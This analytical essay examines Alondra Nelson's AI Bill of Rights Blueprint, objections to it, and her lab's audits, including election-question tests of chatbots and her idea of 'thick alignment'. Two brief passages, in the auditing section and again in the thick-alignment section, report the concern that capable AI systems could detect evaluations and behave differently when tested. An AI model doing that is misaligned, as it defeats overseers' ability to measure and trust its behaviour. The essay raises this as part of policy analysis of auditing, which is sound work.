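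Nelson first replies that states are closer to the harms. A state legislator hears from a constituent whom an algorithm screened out of a job, and can't wait for Washington to act. She thinks Congress has failed to legislate on social media for so long that people now depend on lawsuits, which come years after the injury. One plaintiff in the recent cases against social media companies was a child when the harm occurred and is now about 20.

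She also defends the variety of state laws that companies call a patchwork. California and New York have emphasised disclosure, Texas intent, and Colorado broad duties, and nobody yet knows which approach works best. She argues that letting states keep trying different laws would show which ones fail, and that pressure on Congress to set a national rule would grow once enough states had acted. She concedes that one good law would be better in an ideal democracy, but she objects to removing the state laws while nothing replaces them.

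Joh raised the companies' objection that checking every state's rules is a burden. Nelson answered that companies exaggerate the burden, since states already regulate most insurance and national firms cope with different privacy, employment and consumer laws. Her example of Illinois is less helpful. She noted that Clearview AI kept selling its facial recognition data despite the state's strict biometrics law. That may show that strict state laws don't stop companies from doing business, but it may equally show that companies don't obey them, which would be a problem for anyone who wants the Blueprint's principles to be binding.

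Her reply is strongest on the lack of a federal substitute. If preemption came with a national law that required notice, testing and human review, many people would gain protections they lack today, including everyone in states that have passed no such protections. Preemption without such a law would remove duties under state law and leave only the parts of the Blueprint that no statute can displace, such as its use in classrooms. Nelson's idea of civic architecture emphasises those parts. It explains well how the Blueprint could outlive a hostile Congress, but those parts would do little to help a rejected tenant.

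### "A text without enforcement changes little"

Critics have said since 2022 that companies will ignore a document that nobody can enforce. Lage and colleagues found few traces of the Blueprint even in federal departments during its first year, though their method could have missed many.

Nelson answers that expectations matter before laws do. She told Nelson and Green that the Blueprint "created different expectations for our engagement with these tools", whoever is in the White House. This is plausible, because a person who believes she is owed an explanation is more likely to complain, a complaint gives a legislator a reason to act, and the Blueprint gives that legislator a ready list of protections. New York's bills look like the last step. But public concern about AI has grown for many other reasons, including the chatbots that people now use every day, and Nelson cannot separate out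 the Blueprint's share. In the same spring 2026 interview in which she praised the Blueprint's continuing influence, she said she was "absolutely not" optimistic about law.

Her criticism of the Trump administration also counts against relying on informal influence. She told the Data & Society audience that formal regulation, for all its faults, usually comes with public notice, a comment period and judicial review, and that the administration's preferred tools have none of these. Informal influence has none of them either. She can fairly reply that the Blueprint has no power over anyone and so needs fewer checks. But she would then be conceding the critics' point, because a document that has no power over companies can't make them explain a decision.

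### "Rights are the wrong frame"

The legal scholars Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Aziz Huq argue that rights are the wrong frame for regulating AI. Their objection would apply even if Congress enacted all five of the Blueprint's principles.

A right belongs to a person, who usually has to notice a violation and then pursue it. But many effects of automated systems are hard for any one person to notice. If a policing algorithm keeps sending patrols to the same streets, each resident sees a police car, and only someone with citywide figures sees the pattern. Other decisions involve trade-offs between groups. An agency that scores benefit claims for fraud must choose how high a score triggers an investigation, and lowering that threshold catches more fraud but also troubles more honest claimants. A right to appeal can help a claimant correct a mistake in her own case, but it doesn't determine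 where the agency should set the threshold for everyone.

Nelson's general answer is that rights need institutions to support them. According to Yoder, she said at Harvard that the deepest problem was the lack of institutions, expertise and shared power to govern technology democratically. She proposed independent auditing, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, and regional "public AI labs" working for the public good. An audit or a registry can reveal a pattern that no individual would see. The Blueprint supports her view more than its title suggests, since most of its technical companion sets out what developers should do before anyone complains.

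The objection still counts against her account of the document's influence. Civic architecture is about people naming what they are owed, which works best when someone faces a particular decision, such as a refused loan. It fits less well with the public resistance that has encouraged her most. She told 99% Invisible that local campaigns over data centres and their use of water and electricity had shown that people don't need a doctorate to have a say in AI policy. Those campaigns concern a shared resource and a community's power to refuse. The five principles barely address either, and the campaigners seem to have managed without them.

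### "Such rules hinder innovation"

Nelson has replied to this objection more often than to any other, and her replies don't all do the same work.

In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson disputes the idea that technology moves fast and law lags behind. She argues that some companies create the gap on purpose. Uber entered American cities where the rules on new transport services were unclear, and ride-hailing companies claimed that their technology put them in a new legal category. In Utah, drivers faced tickets and fines until the companies met state requirements on background checks and insurance. She thinks AI companies make a similar claim when they say their products are too new for existing law. Governments can respond by applying existing laws, writing new ones where those fall short, and revising both as they learn. Her example of revision is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework,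 which the agency releases in numbered versions, like software.

The essay is persuasive that a technology's novelty doesn't exempt it from existing law. An employer who uses an algorithm to discriminate is still discriminating, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said in its 2022 guidance on disability law and hiring software. But existing law works quickly only when an agency wants to enforce it. In January 2026, Nelson told the Data & Society audience that the administration had shut down or constrained the agencies she had relied on, including the commission. The ride-hailing story also doesn't settle whether regulation holds back innovation, because someone who likes Uber could say it shows a useful service growing by getting around old rules.

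She has other arguments that rules help. At Northwestern she compared regulation to basketball's three-point line, a constraint that made new kinds of play possible, and at Harvard she said that labour and environmental reforms had spurred new industries. In the Reimagining the Internet interview *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*, she said that societies make trade-offs about technology all the time and need not give up innovation to get safety. These points refute the claim that rules always hinder innovation, but they don't show that a particular rule, such as the Blueprint's demand for fully transparent models in criminal justice, would have few drawbacks.

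In making her argument from trust, she told Nelson and Green that companies want adoption, and that AI won't become a normal part of life in societies where half the public or more distrusts it. So far, people have taken up chatbots in enormous numbers while telling pollsters they distrust AI. Distrust may matter more where a hospital or school chooses a system on other people's behalf, but it has not been the general obstacle she describes.

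In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Nelson argues that the Trump administration has rearranged regulation instead of removing it, and the essay's published abstract calls the result "hyper-regulation". The administration steers AI through investments in private firms, immigration controls and decisions about which research to fund. On the Data & Society panel, she added export controls and the government's stake in the chip maker Intel. If she is right, companies that oppose the Blueprint's approach in the name of free innovation are still subject to government intervention, including tariffs that change from week to week and a $100,000 fee for some skilled workers' visas. A duty to tell an applicant why a computer turned down her mortgage looks modest by comparison. A critic can consistently oppose both kinds of intervention, and the essay gives that critic no reason to think notice and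 testing are cheap. Its argument works better against the administration's claim to have deregulated AI.

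## How the lab's research takes up the principles

At Harvard in October 2025, Nelson called for independent audits, which she had been recommending to the federal government since 2023. She gave that advice through a working group she had started with industry colleagues, chiefly at Google DeepMind. In the Oxford podcast by Nelson and Green, she recalled that policymakers kept hearing about warring camps of AI researchers who agreed on nothing. She therefore recruited people who feared human extinction, others who were more worried about harms already happening, and others who saw mostly benefits, along with former policymakers. Members sign the group's papers as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

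### Advice to the Commerce Department

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Twenty-one members of the AI Policy and Governance Working Group replied that June with *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Policy for AI* (2023). They wanted developers and deployers to evaluate their systems before and after release and publish the relevant results. For high-stakes systems, they wanted the government to require technical access for qualified auditors. They also asked the government to scrutinise terms of use that forbid audits and to consider protecting good-faith researchers from retaliation. They suggested that agencies could hire an independent evaluator when buying an AI tool, and that a central registry could hold the audit reports.

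The group said the documentation developers provide should include, at minimum, "the 'reporting' components of each of the principles" in the Blueprint's technical companion. In these passages, OSTP asks for regular reports on how a system works and performs. This links the group's recommendation directly to all five principles, and it is practical because a regulator could check whether a company had filed the reports.

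The second set of recommendations, in the AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA) on Open Foundation AI* (2024), concerned models with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The 23 signatories opposed wholesale restrictions and recommended a general policy bias towards openness, along with "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release. A developer could release a model in stages, or let outsiders adapt it through a controlled interface without handing over the weights. The group also proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one cybersecurity specialists use for software flaws.

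The signatories doubted that computing power alone could identify risky models. Executive Order 14110 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 took far less computing power to train than many prominent language models and still posed risks.

In their conclusion, they wrote that AI models should be "governed by the principles and practices outlined in initiatives such as" the Blueprint, Biden's order, the NIST framework and OMB's draft memorandum. They dated the comment 27 March 2024, the day before OMB issued the final version. The citation is less developed than the one in 2023, since the group did not explain how each principle would apply to a downloadable model. The *safe and effective systems* principle is especially hard to apply. OSTP wanted someone senior enough to withdraw a failing system, but as the group pointed out, a developer cannot recall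 an open model. Releasing a model in stages only delays the point after which it cannot be withdrawn.

Neither citation is independent evidence of the Blueprint's influence. Nelson signed both papers, and her former OSTP colleagues Friedler and Venkatasubramanian signed one each.

The group has since tried to do more than answer government requests. Christine Custis, a computer scientist who helps run it, told Civic Science Fellows' *Centering the Humanity in Technology* (2025) that its meetings combine private sessions with public workshops, including one in Hawaii for teachers, artists and local residents. She wants "impacted non-users", people affected by a system they never use, to have a say. This resembles the public consultation in the Blueprint's first principle, but Custis did not cite the Blueprint. At Oxford, the group turned to government purchasing, an idea Lander and Nelson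 had raised in 2021. Nelson's model is the advance commitments governments made to buy Covid vaccines. A government could similarly offer to buy AI that meets a public need, such as wider access to health information.

### What an audit can establish

Nelson and ten co-authors, including Aidinoff and Armstrong, wrote *Auditing AI*, a short introduction to auditing for general readers. They call themselves the Marquand House Collective, after the Princeton house where they began writing. The book starts with failures such as false arrests based on facial recognition and hiring software that favored men, then describes audits that led governments or companies to change course. MIT Press has made it free to read, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026).

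Nelson explained the auditing method in her interview with Reimagining the Internet. Auditors first ask what a system is supposed to achieve, because its owners often have only a vague idea that it will make things better or more efficient. They turn the answer into a benchmark, such as less fraud or more people served. They then get the data they need to check whether the system does its job and how it affects people. They have to repeat the audit because the system's training data and settings keep changing.

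She traces auditing to the tests that lawyers and local activists ran on landlords in and around New York, in which white and Black couples tried to rent the same homes. If the couples differ only in race and landlords repeatedly treat them differently, race is the likely reason. An auditor can test hiring software the same way, by submitting matched job applications, without seeing its code. But to find out whether a fraud model wrongly flags one group more often, the auditor needs to know which claims were honest, and usually only the agency has those records.

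A disparity may also be justified. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book, describes the debates over Life Years from Transplant, a method for deciding who should be first in line for a kidney. Auditors measured how its results differed by age, gender, geography and race. Such figures can show that older patients would receive fewer kidneys, but not whether a younger patient's extra years of life justify the difference. The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers only unjustified differences, so someone other than the auditor has to defend or reject the reason for a difference.

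A system can also work exactly as its owner intended and still mislead its users. American Airlines' reservation system, SABRE, favored the company's own flights in its displays. When rivals complained, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1983 that this advantage was the reason for building the system. An audit that measured only whether SABRE booked seats correctly would have missed this bias.

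Safety is harder to establish, because an audit can find failures but can't prove that none remain. In its 2023 recommendations, the working group added that highly capable systems could increasingly detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. A good test result would then be weaker evidence of how the system will behave in use.

The book is related by theme to the Blueprint's first two principles, in which OSTP asked for independent evaluation and measurements of disparity. Nelson presents auditing as a practice that began with fair housing campaigns, decades before the Blueprint.

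### Testing chatbots on election questions

The lab has run its own audits through the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration with the news organisation Proof News. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a workshop at Columbia University in January 2024. There, more than 40 election officials, AI and election experts, and journalists tested five models: Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. Venkatasubramanian was among the testers.

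The test used questions that voters might ask about registration, polling places, identification and vote counting, and avoided trick questions. According to Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries*, software sent each question to all five models at once. Teams of two to six people then checked the answers and voted on whether each was inaccurate, incomplete, biased or harmful. An answer could count as harmful if it interfered with someone's access to their rights. The analysis covered 130 answers to 26 questions.

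Teams of raters judged by majority that about half of the answers were inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers rated inaccurate, compared with nearly half of Claude's and more than 60% of the other three models'. No model gave the correct answer that Texas would not allow a voter to wear a MAGA hat at the polls. Llama 2 answered that Californians could vote by text message. When asked where to vote in a majority-Black part of Philadelphia, Gemini answered that no voting precinct with that postcode existed. Only one question, about evidence that the 2020 election was stolen, got five answers that every rater accepted, perhaps because the companies had prepared their models for it.

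The sample was small, and the organisers did not choose the questions at random. Raters could see which company made each model, and they voted in front of their teammates. The ranking of the four weaker models is therefore unreliable, but many of the errors are mistakes about election law that anyone can check.

Meta's spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2 through an API, an interface for software developers, instead of Meta AI, the company's public chatbot. Google also pointed out that the test had not used its consumer app. Anthropic said it did not retrain Claude often enough to provide real-time election information, and that it was trying out a pop-up to send voters to a nonpartisan guide. The pop-up would not appear through the API. OpenAI promised to keep improving, and Mistral did not reply.

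Meta was right that the test could not show what Meta AI users saw. But "meaningless" is too strong, because other companies offered Llama 2 to the public through their own chatbots, without Meta AI's safeguards.

For the October 2024 follow-up, the team worked with Factchequeado, which fact-checks claims aimed at Latino communities. They asked five models, some of them newer versions, 25 questions about voting in Arizona in English and Spanish. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* gives inaccuracy rates of 52% for Spanish and 43% for English in its main text, but 50% and 40% in a summary box. In Arizona, "federal only" voters are people who have not proved their citizenship. When asked in Spanish what the term meant, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico.

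The checkers rated 125 answers in each language, so the gap is about 11 answers. They counted broken links as inaccuracies. Meta again objected that Llama was a component for developers. Anthropic said it had adjusted its systems to recognise election questions in Spanish.

These results are now out of date. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports error rates of 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI answers in autumn 2025, and no factual errors from either early in 2026. The answers still left things out, with ChatGPT mentioning a state's official election site only 39.4% of the time and giving incomplete lists of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor.

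A broader test in June 2026 did find errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put ordinary voting questions about ten states to six models with web search switched on. In English, 12% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, compared with 18% in Spanish. The share that was both accurate and complete was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89% and 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61% and 38%. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, which made the test harder. Since each study used its own questions and scoring, the fall from half to 12% is only a rough measure of progress. The gap between the languages has persisted even as error rates in English have fallen.

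The election tests apply the Blueprint's call for independent testing in realistic conditions, and the Spanish results are also relevant to discrimination. On its page about the project, the Institute for Advanced Study refers to "fundamental rights and access to basic opportunities", which is close to the Blueprint's scope. The project resembles the Blueprint in theme and wording, but it is not presented as a test of the five principles.

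### Thick alignment

The election tests put into practice an argument that Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had made six months earlier in a *Science* editorial, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" (13 July 2023). They wrote that technical research alone could not make AI safe, and called for a sociotechnical approach, which also examines the people and institutions around a system. This broadens the Blueprint's first principle, because a model that passes a laboratory test can still mislead a voter in Nevada.

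In "An ELSI for AI", also in *Science*, Nelson looked to genetics for a way to organise such work. ELSI, short for ethical, legal and social implications, is a field of research that began with the Human Genome Project. In the Nelson and Green podcast, she said the field had proved its worth when a Chinese scientist edited human embryos. Years of discussion had not stopped him, but scientists around the world condemned him almost at once. By contrast, when a young person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, people still argue about whether the chatbot was to blame.

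The comparison makes ELSI look somewhat better than it should. The scientist deliberately broke a norm that his colleagues recognised, whereas the cause of a suicide is hard to establish however much ethicists have prepared. Even in Nelson's best case, ELSI produced a quick judgement but did not prevent what the scientist did.

Thick alignment is Nelson's more ambitious version of the same idea. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a system to act in line with people's instructions, preferences or values. In the usual technical approach, developers check that a range of inputs gives reliable outputs. Nelson calls this "thin alignment" and regards it as the bare minimum. "Thick" comes from Clifford Geertz, an anthropologist at IAS, who used "thick description" for an account of behaviour that includes the relationships and meanings around it. Nelson describes thick alignment as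 a "much richer conversation upstream". It starts before release, continues through deployment and includes people from many disciplines. One aim is to anticipate how people will really use a product.

Nelson's main example is companion chatbots. A developer might test a chatbot for reliable answers and release it, then find people using it as a therapist or a partner. Nelson thinks these are natural uses, so a developer should consider them in advance.

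Thick alignment adds to the five principles, which work best when a system makes or informs a decision about someone. A teenager attached to a chatbot has no decision to appeal, and an explanation of how the model works may not help. The *safe and effective systems* principle covers foreseeable harm, but thick alignment also concerns whether people want the relationship that a product creates. Nelson developed it separately from the Blueprint, and the connection is again thematic.

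But she is too hard on the technical work. Thick alignment needs thin alignment to succeed first, because a society could agree on how a companion chatbot should treat a lonely teenager and still be unable to make one behave that way, particularly if the model acts differently during testing.

It is also hard to tell when anyone has achieved thick alignment. Nelson promises only that people will have "at least thought about" harm, not that it will end, so a chatbot that hurts someone might still be thickly aligned. An outsider could check whether the company had written down likely unplanned uses before release, whether parents and teenagers had taken part, and whether the product had changed as a result. These checks would mostly repeat the consultation and monitoring OSTP had already asked for. They would not settle whose values should take priority when a lonely user wants a chatbot companion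 and a parent wants to ban it.

### Beyond individual rights

The lab's current work moves further from the case of one person facing one decision. The Institute for Advanced Study lists the cumulative impact of algorithmic systems among its projects. In environmental policy, cumulative impact means the combined burden of many pollution sources on one place, and the harms of algorithms can add up in a similar way. For example, one mistaken record could lead a landlord's screening tool to reject a man, an insurer's model to raise his premium and an employer's software to rank him last. Each company might test its own system and find nothing alarming. The Blueprint would let him appeal each decision separately, but nobody would be responsible for the combined effect.

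The lab's work on the political economy of AI concerns who owns and profits from the technology. On the Oxford podcast, Nelson described AI governance as "David and Goliath", with perhaps five to seven enormous companies against everyone else. Government contracts can worsen this imbalance by tying agencies to a supplier for years. In response, she favours projects that let large numbers of people deliberate together about AI. At a dinner for heads of state during the Paris AI summit, she argued that people confuse AI's function, which may be efficiency, with its purpose, which should be to help people. The Blueprint touches on purpose where it says that testing may lead to a decision not to launch, but the company would normally make that decision.

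SINAI, short for Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Narratives of AI, is the furthest from the five principles. Nelson works on it with Moira Weigel, Carina Albrecht and Yolanda Yujin Zhang. A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared picture of the future that people hope to reach through technology. At the October 2026 event hosted by Hendrix and Tucker, Nelson said she had spent 18 months reading the manifestos of technology companies and investors. In one of them, Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that Peter Thiel helped to launch, mourns the Ford Nucleon, a 1958 design for a nuclear-powered car, and the commercial space flights that Arthur C. Clarke expected in 1968. Nelson reads the manifesto as blaming these failures on a loss of nerve.

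She wants to know who gets to build the future, a question that a right to notice or appeal does not address. Investors' stories deserve study because investors can pay for the futures they describe. But a close reading of a manifesto reveals only what its writers want others to believe. To show that the manifesto changed a law or a product, the SINAI researchers would need other evidence, such as interviews with the people who decided on the change.
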